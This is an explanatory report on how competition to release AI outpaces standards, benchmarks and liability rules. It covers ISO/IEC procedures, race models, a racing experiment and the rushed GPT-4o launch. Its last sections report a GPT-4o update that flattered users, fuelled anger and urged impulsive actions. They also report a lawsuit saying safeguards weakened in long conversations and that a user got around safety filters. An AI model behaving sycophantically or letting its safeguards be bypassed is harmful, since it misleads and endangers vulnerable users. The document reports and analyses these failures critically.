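# Competitive pressure to deploy AI faster than shared standards, benchmarks and guardrails develop

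## The race to release AI and the rules meant to keep products safe

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete partly on speed. A company that releases a system early can win customers and gather data on real use before its rivals have a comparable product, which economists call a first-mover advantage. The committees and legislatures that write technical standards, safety tests and legal definitions for these products work more slowly because many parties have to agree on the text. Consumers may therefore be using an AI product well before there is agreement on what makes it safe.

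The European Union ran into this problem in late 2022. Its officials had spent more than a year on a draft AI law that assumed each system would serve one use. Then the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that passed 100 million users within two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft. The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, use the episode to show how quickly a new product can make a legal text outdated.

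### Standards, benchmarks and guardrails

A standard is a published specification, agreed by a recognised body, for how a product or process should work or be tested. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models (the trained programs that generate a chatbot's answers). A guardrail is a technical or procedural limit on what an AI product does or who may use it.

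Claude, the chatbot of the US company Anthropic, shows how standards, benchmarks and guardrails differ. When Anthropic launched the Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it described the model as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested. The same announcement described a guardrail that sends queries on some topics to the company's next most capable model, because Fable 5's skill in areas such as cybersecurity could help someone do serious damage. Only organisations that pass Anthropic's verification programmes can use a sister model, Claude Mythos 5.2, according to the company's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

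Anthropic itself decides which scores to publish and which topics trigger the switch to another model, whereas a standard would take some of those decisions away from the seller. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, published a draft standard in July 2026. It is a template listing the facts that developers should or could publish about their models and training data.

A guardrail, if it works, protects a user directly at the moment of use. A benchmark helps only when somebody acts on the score, such as a buyer who picks the better product or a developer who holds back a bad one, and it covers only what its tasks measure. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe tone, relevance and conversational flow as problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks". Developers also have not agreed on how to run such tests. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices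 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". A standard protects users less directly but more widely, because it gives customers, regulators and courts criteria that the seller did not write alone.

### How a consensus standard comes about

Two bodies with worldwide membership write AI standards jointly: ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission. Their members are national standards bodies. ISO/IEC (2026) lay down the stages in their common *Directives*:

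| Stage | What happens | Default time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Committee members vote on whether to start | 12 weeks |
| Preparation | Experts write a working draft | No fixed period |
| Committee | National bodies comment on the draft | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

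To start a project, two-thirds of the committee members voting must approve it, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must also promise to provide experts. The wider public can comment at the enquiry stage, when, as ISO explains, national bodies circulate the draft to as many interested parties at home as they can and base their votes on the comments. The draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating committee members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The same thresholds apply to the final text.

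Consensus in this system does not require unanimity. ISO/IEC define it as general agreement without sustained opposition on matters of substance from any important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leaders judge whether it has been reached. Mueller and Yoo describe a hypothetical case in which civil society groups, which speak for users, make up 15% of the participants and most of them object to a standard. The standard can still pass by consensus if practically everyone else agrees and has made a genuine effort to meet the objections.

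The default periods in the table add up to 44 weeks, without any time for drafting. Committees may also take up to 16 weeks to prepare the final text after the enquiry vote, and the central office up to 12 more to circulate it. A committee can shorten the process to 20 weeks of voting by cutting the proposal vote to eight weeks, skipping the committee draft, and, if the text needs no technical change, going straight from a successful enquiry vote to publication. ISO/IEC cancel any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. Under an older ISO planning chart, committees can choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months from the project's approval to publication.

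The Publicly Available Specification is a lighter document for urgent market needs. Its only compulsory stage is an eight-week ballot decided by simple majority. It is faster to produce but has less authority, because competing specifications on the same subject may coexist. If a standard looks likely to arrive so late that the market will have adopted something else, the *Directives* require the committee to cancel the project or turn it into another kind of document.

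NIST has tried to shorten the process by writing thorough "zero drafts" that a standards body can use as a starting point. It started the pilot in March 2025 and released the documentation template, as an initial public draft, 16 months later. NIST will revise the template and then submit it to a standards body as a proposal, the stage shown in the first row of the table. Part of the delay is scientific. In GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said that the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate the older predictive systems that companies still deploy alongside newer ones.

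### One company's releases in 2026

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list eleven launches of Claude models between 5 February and 7 October 2026. A twelfth, Fable 5.2, followed on 9 November. The twelve launches came 25 days apart on average and all fell within 40 weeks, which is shorter than the default waiting periods for a single ISO/IEC standard.

Some of those launches were smaller or cheaper models, so following one product line gives a fairer comparison. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The gaps were six to ten weeks, all shorter than the 12 weeks that national bodies get for the enquiry vote. Access can change even faster. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its launch, and restored it on 1 July.

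The dates do not show why Anthropic released each model when it did, or how long it tested each one. A standard also does not need rewriting for every new version of a model, just as a rule on car brakes does not need rewriting for every new car. The mismatch in timing does harm only when a new model breaks an assumption in the text, as ChatGPT did with the EU's draft.

### Duties before release and liability after harm

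Consumer protection law, which prohibits deceptive, unfair or unsafe dealings with buyers and users, can impose duties before a product's release or liability after it causes harm. Duties before release can include testing the product, documenting its risks or obtaining a licence. Liability after harm allows an injured user to claim compensation or a regulator to seek a penalty. Duties before release can prevent the injury, but lawmakers have to foresee what to require. Liability is based on the facts of a real case, but it applies only after the harm has happened, and the victim usually has to prove its cause. It can cover AI products without a special statute. As Mueller and Yoo point out, a firm whose careless development or use of AI injures someone can already face claims for negligence or a defective product.

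Both routes depend on terms such as "defective" having a settled meaning. To decide whether a product is defective, a court has to compare it with something, and a recognised standard is a natural candidate. Mueller and Yoo note that compliance may count as evidence that a firm took reasonable care, though it does not decide the case. Without a standard, each side hires experts to say what a sensible developer would have done.

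The word "deceptive" is similarly hard to apply. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it made a claim about the model's benchmark scores and said it had made the model "safe for general use". Outsiders can check the scores if the tests and the conditions for running them stay fixed. There is no agreed test for the safety claim, and a judge would first have to decide what safety means for a chatbot.

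When a law applies only to "high-risk" AI or a similar category, the definition of that category determines whether a company has any duty at all. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in a class with heavier obligations if its training took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). A Californian bill, SB 1047, would have set its threshold at 10²⁶, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. A few months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with considerably less training computation. Analysts dispute the published estimates of what R1 cost to train. Still, the case shows how a computation threshold can become a poor indicator of danger after legislators choose it. Both texts provided for updating the figure, but a formal amendment takes time.

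### The claim in four steps

The argument that competition outruns consumer protection breaks down into four steps, and different cases test each of them.

1. Competition shortens the time before release. Rivals may each lower their safety effort because the others might, a pattern known as a race to the bottom. A market model with a laboratory experiment tests the logic; the fast launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the companies' own safety commitments test it against conduct.
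2. Standards take longer than product cycles. The main case is the EU's AI Act, for which the European standards bodies missed their deadlines.
3. Shifting definitions and benchmarks leave consumer safeguards without a fixed test. Colorado's AI law supplies the definitions. The benchmark case is Llama 4, a model from Meta, in a field where scores can rise steeply within months.
4. Protection should therefore come earlier, before the product reaches users. Three kinds of mechanism attempt this: Utah's staged permission for AI to prescribe medicines, laws that require safety features in chatbots, and the pairing of EU product liability with outside verification in US states.

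One step can be wrong while others hold. A company with no rivals might still release AI faster than any committee could write standards, in which case the second step would be true and the first irrelevant. The fourth step is a recommendation, and it follows from the other three only if early protection can work before the standards exist.

### The case against early standards

Mueller and Yoo favour standards over legislation, partly because they expect standards bodies to adapt faster than parliaments. That is compatible with the second step, which compares standards with products. But they also warn that people who standardise a technology before anyone has built and tested it have to guess what will work. The result may be a standard that nobody adopts or, worse, one that companies follow but that gives only an illusion of safety.

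In the 1980s, for example, ISO planned a complete architecture for computer networks, Open Systems Interconnection, in advance and with the backing of many governments. It turned out to be far too complex to be practical. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a looser group of engineers, judged proposals by working implementations before approving them, and its protocols became the internet's standards.

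Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, extends the argument to consumer risk. Yoo argues that standards should provide a basis for judging how AI systems perform in the real world after release, and should compare their risk with that of whatever people would otherwise use, rather than with zero risk. Yoo draws on Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which argued in 2024 that rules written in advance around typical uses would either miss harms nobody yet knew about or cost more than they were worth. The Australian government has since shelved its plan for mandatory AI guardrails.

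Developers learn things from a model's use that they miss in testing. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had picked up a rise in flagged content. No committee could have reacted that fast. But OpenAI learned of the problem through customers' use of the model, and this weakens the comparison with network protocols. The failure of ISO's architecture mostly wasted engineers' work, whereas a chatbot that fails in use can hurt the person typing. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this in presenting the opposing case, that waiting for proven techniques may expose the public to avoidable danger.

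The objection is strongest against standards that prescribe a particular technique, and NIST has taken it into account. Its second zero draft, on testing and evaluation, is meant to offer a general framework without specific test methods. That should keep the text from becoming outdated quickly, but it also lets each company pick its own tests, so the draft would do little to help a buyer choose between two chatbots.

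## A market model and an experiment on racing against a rival

The first step of the argument is that companies release AI sooner and test it less because they fear losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes this idea in a model where several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which represents its chance of avoiding a disaster. Choosing more safety slows a team down. In the version of the model restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

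A simple calculation shows why closer races are more dangerous. Suppose that losing is as bad for a team as a disaster, and that each team knows the other's capability. The team that is behind will cut its safety to zero if that gives it any chance of winning. To be sure of winning, a leader whose capability is 0.1 higher has to keep its safety level down to about 0.1, so the chance of a disaster is about 90%. With a lead of 0.8, the chance would be about 20%.

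*Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill, and that teams take greater risks when they know more about each other. The effect of extra teams depends on the model's set-up. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) analyses a contest that threatens everyone's survival if unsafe activity crosses an unknown threshold. In that contest, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless.

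Both models describe a contest for a single prize, but in a chatbot market several companies can sell at once, and any of them can withdraw a product that turns out badly.

### Releasing now or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents a model closer to such a market. Each firm decides whether to release its product in the first of two periods, in the second, or never.

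In the simplest case, there is one firm, which does not know whether its product is safe. A safe product earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period and also benefits consumers. An unsafe one harms society, and the firm pays only part of the cost, through its legal liability. If the firm releases the product in the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe product before the second period. If the firm waits, it can run a beta test, a trial before public release, which may miss an unsafe product but never flags a safe one as unsafe.

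Suppose, for illustration, that the product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, liability is also 1, and both periods matter equally. Releasing at once gives a 40% chance of earning 1 twice and a 60% chance of losing 1, for an expected profit of 0.2. If the firm waits, it gives up the first period's profit but avoids some of the losses. With a test that catches 80% of unsafe products, waiting has an expected profit of 0.28, so the firm waits. With a test that catches only half, waiting has an expected profit of 0.1, so the firm releases at once. Besides bringing in the first period's sales, early release lets the firm learn about the product, but this learning has no value if the firm cannot undo the release.

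Choi and colleagues then add a second, identical firm and two further assumptions:

- The risks of the two products are correlated, because AI companies build on similar methods. If one product is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too.
- A firm that releases first, with a safe product, keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. Firms that release at the same time split the market equally.

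Each firm sees only its own test results, but both see what happens to a released product. A firm that waits can therefore learn from its rival's release as well as its own test.

### Three small games

The second firm can change the decision in three ways. The games below use invented payoffs and do not come from the paper. Each firm chooses whether to release now or wait, and the numbers are each firm's profits.

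| Game | Both wait | Both release | One releases alone | Its rival, who waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 each | 6 each | 12 | 4 |
| Fear of missing out | 10 each | 6 each | 9 | 4 |
| Free-riding | 4 each | 10 each | 3 | 11 |

In the race game, if a firm's rival waits, the firm earns 12 by releasing and 10 by waiting. If the rival releases, the firm earns 6 by releasing and 4 by waiting. Releasing is better either way, so both release and earn 6, although each would have earned 10 if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait does not help unless somebody can enforce it, because each firm gains by breaking it.

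The fear-of-missing-out game differs in one number. A firm that releases alone earns 9, less than the 10 it would get if both waited. If each firm trusts the other to wait, neither has a reason to release. But if a firm expects its rival to release, it does better by releasing too, earning 6 instead of 4. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. With these payoffs, a firm does better by releasing if it thinks the chance that its rival will release is above one in three. A credible assurance could be enough to keep both firms waiting.

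In the free-riding game, firms find out whether their products work by releasing them, and each would like the other to go first. If the rival releases, a firm earns 11 by waiting and 10 by releasing too. If the rival waits, the firm earns 4 by also waiting and 3 by releasing alone. Both therefore wait and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 10 each by releasing together.

A rule requiring both firms to wait would raise each firm's profit from 6 to 10 in the race game, but would force them into the poor outcome in the free-riding game. The table includes only profits, so it doesn't show whether the public would gain from the delay.

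Only the order of the payoffs matters for working out which outcomes are stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the same caution about its own table, which presents the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper then disputes that picture, arguing that racing is not in a competitor's own interest because people may overestimate the prize and because racing makes opponents more likely to race. Much of the disagreement about AI races is about which payoffs belong in the table.

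### What turns waiting into a race

In the model, the payoffs depend on the risk, the quality of the test and the size of the first mover's advantage. In the simplest case, the beta test is perfect. A firm then learns nothing from early release that it would not learn from the test, so the only reason to hurry is the head start. A head start is valuable only if both products are safe, because if only one is safe, the firm that makes it gets the whole market regardless of who released first. The expected value of the head start is therefore the chance that both products are safe, multiplied by the first mover's market share in excess of one half.

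In another example, a product has a 52% chance of being unsafe. As before, liability equals the profit from a safe product and both periods count equally. A firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.04 in the first period, so two firms acting together would wait. If a first mover keeps 60% of the market and the risks are perfectly correlated, there is a 48% chance that both products are safe, and the head start is worth 0.048. That is more than the expected loss, so each firm releases regardless of what the other does, as in the race game.

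If the risks are independent, the chance that both products are safe falls to 23%, and the head start is worth only 0.023, too little to justify releasing alone. But if the rival releases, the two firms share the market and each bears half the expected loss, or 0.02, so releasing too is still worthwhile. This is the fear-of-missing-out game. If the first mover keeps only 55% of the market, the head start is worth 0.012 and both firms wait.

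In this calculation, similar technologies make firms less careful, even though the firms could fail together. This is because similarity also raises the chance that both products succeed and the firms have to compete for the market.

Firms free-ride only when the test is less accurate. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, the chance of an unsafe product is 60%, the test catches 70% of unsafe products and a first mover keeps 55% of the market. If its rival releases, a firm has an expected payoff of 0.18 from waiting, because it enters only after the rival's product has proved safe, and 0.10 from releasing at the same time. If its rival waits, the firm's expected payoff is about 0.05 from waiting and 0.02 from releasing alone. Both firms therefore wait, although each would earn twice as much if they released together.

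Better testing does not necessarily prevent a race. When the risks are perfectly correlated, a race occurs only if the test is accurate enough, because only then would the two firms be jointly better off waiting. With a poor test, early release is their best way to learn, so they would release early even without competition. An industry could therefore improve its pre-release tests and still have firms release products before using those tests.

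### The three regimes

For the general case, Choi and colleagues keep liability equal to the profit from a safe product and give both periods the same weight. They then compare what competing firms do with what would maximise the firms' joint profit. They call the outcome a race to the bottom if both firms release in the first period when joint profit would be highest if neither did. Entry is insufficient if fewer firms release than would maximise joint profit. There is no distortion if the firms' choices match those that maximise joint profit.

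| Chance that a product is unsafe | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% to 67% | Race to the bottom if the first mover keeps a large enough share of the market, otherwise insufficient entry |
| 67% to 73% | Insufficient entry |
| Above 73% | No distortion: neither firm releases in the first period |

The market share a first mover must keep for a race to occur rises quickly with the risk. By the paper's formulas, it must be more than 61% when the risk is 55%, more than 75% at 60%, and more than 93% at 65%.

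Choi and colleagues label a regime a race to the bottom if a race occurs for at least some combinations of test accuracy and correlation. They also assume here that firms facing two stable outcomes settle on the one that is better for both firms. Without that assumption, races driven by fear of missing out also appear in parts of the insufficient-entry regime.

The starting point is 50% because liability is set equal to profit. A company seems unlikely to sell a product that is more likely than not to be unsafe, but if liability were nine times the profit, the starting point would be 10%. Below the starting point, the first period is profitable by itself, and even two firms acting together would release at once. If such a release is bad for the public, it is because the firms do not pay for enough of the harm, since competition has not changed their decision.

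The model of Choi and colleagues is more reassuring at the top of the risk range, where firms hold back. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about artificial general intelligence. In that model, rivals race however large the catastrophe is, because the winner gains a sizeable advantage and everyone shares the damage. A firm in Choi and colleagues' model avoids liability by keeping its own unsafe product off the market, but waiting offers much less protection if a rival's failure would ruin it as well. For most consumer harms, such as a chatbot's bad advice, the assumption that each firm pays for the harm its own product causes seems closer to the truth.

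### Liability can align incentives without stopping a race

A firm that pays for only part of the harm it causes may release too early even without a rival. Choi and colleagues derive the level of liability that removes this problem. If the total harm is D, the firm's profit from a safe product is 1 and the consumers' benefit is C, liability should be

L = D / (1 + C).

The reasoning is that the firm receives only 1 out of a total benefit of 1 + C, so it should bear the same fraction of the harm. If an unsafe product causes harm of 12 and a safe one gives consumers a benefit of 2, the firm's liability should be 4. In a single period without testing, releasing the product benefits society on average if the chance that it is unsafe is below 20%, and a firm with a liability of 4 would use the same threshold. If the firm had to pay the full 12, it would release only below about 8%, and consumers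 would lose some products worth having. If it had to pay only 1, it would release at any risk below 50%.

With two firms, this level of liability aligns their joint interest with society's, but each firm may not follow that joint interest because it still gains from getting ahead of the other. In the case with a perfect test, higher liability would eventually stop the race too, since it increases the expected loss without changing the value of the head start. But it would also deter releases that benefit the public. It is hard to say whether actual liability rules come near the formula, because a court would need estimates of both the harm and the benefit.

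Choi and colleagues therefore propose measures to address the causes of the race. Public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could reduce the first mover's advantage. Giving academic researchers more access to computing power and data could make the technology more varied. They accept that governments may have few ways to change either factor, particularly when fear of missing out drives the race. In that case, they write, direct regulation based on risk assessment may be justified.

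Their case for delay applies when the possible harm is large and the second period does not matter much more than the first. If the future market matters far more, early release can be better for society even when the possible harm is large. A test may miss the fault during the wait, and an unsafe product could then reach users when more is at stake. This reasoning formalizes Yoo's argument for judging AI systems by their real-world performance. It assumes that a withdrawn product does no further damage, which is more plausible for a faulty software update than for a leaked medical record.

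The model does not show how often races happen, because Choi and colleagues did not estimate any of its quantities from market data. The most important unknown is the size of the first mover's advantage. They expect this advantage to come from user data, from AI that speeds up the development of its successor, and from the cost to customers of switching. But they also cite work suggesting that the advantage from data may be weak if rivals can obtain the same data or if additional data soon stop helping. The firms in the model are identical and cannot spend money to make their products safer, so the model covers when firms release a product but not how much safety work they do beforehand. In an extension where competition also reduces profits, an outright race occurs under a wider range of conditions.

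### An experiment with a rival and a risk

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race. They started from a type of model that Han helped develop in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe developers pay a cost and move more slowly, while unsafe developers run a personal risk. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs.

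Each participant played the part of a company. In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved a player forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved a player forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points right away. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

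Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict that person's moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

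Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing these results. Its participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other versions is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. They also ran the versions on different dates with different mixes of participants. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% version and 23% of the 60% version.

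The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers had not committed to testing. These patterns may be real, but a new experiment is needed to confirm them. In the clearest one, participants who had just played Safe had about 1.9 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe. A second analysis gave each pair its own baseline, in case some pairs were simply more aggressive than others. This reduced the figure to about 1.3, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

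The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In an analysis that let the effect of position depend on both players' previous moves, participants who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just played Safe. That result is barely significant if the analysis includes the participant's first move, and not significant if it doesn't. Among participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with slightly more Unsafe play from those who were further ahead. A simpler analysis of all the moves together also found slightly more Unsafe play from participants who were ahead, though again the effect was not significant.

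Fernández Domingos and Han then simulated a population using four simple strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move. The simulation reproduced the broad differences between the risk levels. But they had chosen the strategies based on the experimental results, so the match is not independent confirmation.

Every participant in the experiment had a rival, and no group played alone for comparison. The study can therefore show how people reacted to a rival's moves, but not whether having a rival made them less safe.

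Mutual Unsafe play was a race to the bottom in only two of the three versions. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. In the last two versions, both players would have done far better by playing Safe, yet more than half of all moves were Unsafe. Competitive pressure may explain this. People may also have found the risk hard to calculate or been willing to gamble with small sums.

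### Can paid participants stand in for companies?

The participants were 28 years old on average and received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. A company deciding on a release has lawyers, safety staff and investors, and a mistake can cost it far more than one product's earnings, so it may be more careful than the participants were. But it also has more to lose by falling behind, and a manager whose career depends on a launch may not weigh the risks as the company's owners would. The experiment does not show which of these differences matters more.

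The game is harder to compare with competition between companies because participants saw each other's moves, earnings and accumulated risk after every round. A company sees when its rival releases a product, but it usually cannot see which tests the rival skipped. If people respond mainly to unsafe behaviour they can observe, companies may respond less than the participants did, or they may wrongly assume that a rival skipped tests and respond to that.

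The other feature is that only the unsafe player could suffer the setback in the experiment, so participants who acted unsafely risked their own bonus. An unsafe AI product, however, can injure customers who had no say in the decision. Concern for users might make a company more careful than the participants were, but a low chance of having to pay for the harm might make it less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their design leaves out harm to others, regulation, reputation and the presence of many competitors.

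The tendency to respond in kind to a rival's move is the finding that carries over best to AI companies. Participants in other experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas often do the same. This makes a chain of retaliation between AI companies plausible, but measuring the size of the effect in a market requires evidence on what companies release or hold back.

### Expert opinion on competitive pressure

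Many specialists believe that competition makes AI more dangerous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks over the five years to 2030. They gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition at 16.6% if companies and governments took no additional measures, and at about 7% if they took practical, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

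Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Some participants volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Panel members also rated only the risks they said they knew about. Han, who co-wrote the paper on the experiment, is also one of the survey's many authors, a large number of whom served on the panel, so the survey is not entirely separate from the research on AI races.

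The wording of the question matters even more, because the description given to the experts said that racing increases the risk of companies or states releasing unsafe and error-prone systems. Their ratings show how serious they expected the consequences to be, but cannot test whether competition has that effect. When the experts from all fields each chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

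## GPT-4o, a fast launch and a withdrawn update

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and speech, in a live broadcast on 13 May 2024. Google opened its annual developer conference, Google I/O, the next day. That morning The Information, a technology news site, wrote that OpenAI might have drawn some attention from Google. Lawyers for several families and for the state of Florida have since cited the launch as proof that OpenAI put speed before safety. Less than a year after the launch, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the update flattered users and encouraged harmful impulses.

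### Testing before the launch

In 2023 OpenAI set up a preparedness team to test new models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack computer systems. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the team's new protocol. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed these evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people familiar with the work spoke to the newspaper anonymously, and one complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

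Other details in the article favour OpenAI. Employees expected the model to pass. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough for the tests, although the team would not want to work that way again. In April he had agreed with company leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and promised to allow more time in future.

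Three months later, *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI chose 13 May for the launch because it knew Google would show new AI features on the 14th. Safety staff had nine days and asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more. Murati had sometimes delayed earlier launches after such requests, but this time she said the date could not change.

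The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* made the launch widely known. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* goes further than the press reports in its account of the launch.

| Question | Reported from unnamed sources | Alleged by the Raine family | OpenAI's position |
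|---|---|---|---|
| How long did testing last? | A week, or nine days | One week instead of the planned months | One week for the catastrophic-risk tests, which was tight but sufficient |
| Why 13 May? | To take attention from Google's event | Altman moved the launch forward from later in the year to beat Google | Only internal safety and readiness processes determine release dates |
| Who refused extra time? | Murati | Altman | The company followed a "deliberate and empirical safety process" |
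| Was the model ready? | A preliminary assessment said yes, but testing was not entirely finished | No, because the deadline made proper testing impossible | Yes |

The family took the one-week figure from press reports, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm it. The family also claims that OpenAI had planned a later launch and that Altman personally overruled the safety staff. Neither claim appears in either press report, and the family's lawyers will need documents or witnesses to prove them.

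Kahn and colleagues also reported that, after the launch, a safety researcher found GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk of persuading people to change their views or take action. OpenAI had rated the risk "medium", and its own rules barred it from releasing a model rated high. OpenAI replied that the later tests were methodologically flawed and did not reflect the model's actual risk.

### Would longer testing have helped?

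Even if OpenAI shortened its testing to beat Google, longer testing might not have protected Adam Raine. The disputed week was for tests of catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, and a model can pass those tests and still respond badly to a distressed teenager. OpenAI did have outside testers look at self-harm, among many other subjects, according to its *GPT-4o System Card*.

The family's stronger argument is that OpenAI originally tested GPT-4o with single questions. Their lawyers infer this from safety results that OpenAI published in August 2025 for GPT-5, a later model, with GPT-4o for comparison. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when tested with single questions but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

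These figures suggest that single questions were a poor test for a product that Raine, by the family's account, used for almost four hours a day. They don't show that the launch date was to blame, since a team with three months could have run the same test. OpenAI also had later chances to find the problem. Raine began using ChatGPT four months after the launch, and the company issued five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year.

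The family also makes an allegation about a deliberate change to ChatGPT's guidelines. OpenAI had previously instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted self-harm. Five days before the launch, the company replaced those guidelines with new ones that instructed ChatGPT to help people with mental health problems feel heard, give them crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". Edelson PC argues that OpenAI wanted to keep users engaged. But a flat refusal can also leave a person in crisis without help, so the wording alone does not establish the motive. Extra weeks of testing would have exposed a problem with this instruction only if the testers had held long conversations like Raine's.

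OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing on 25 November 2025. It argued that Raine had violated its terms of use and disguised his intentions in order to get around safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The company also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told CNBC that OpenAI had ignored the evidence of a rushed launch, as Asianet Newsable reported.

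### The update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to give ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, and expected the change to be fairly subtle. It explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

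Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through four kinds of check:

1. **Offline tests** measured the model's performance on fixed sets of tasks, such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good.
2. **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some disliked the change in tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy.
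3. **Safety evaluations** could block a launch. They mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
4. **A user trial**, known as an A/B test, gave the new version to a small number of people and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

None of the release checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The test results were good, but a few experts were uneasy. OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

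The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a product with 500 million weekly users, the faulty version was fully live for about three days before OpenAI began withdrawing it.

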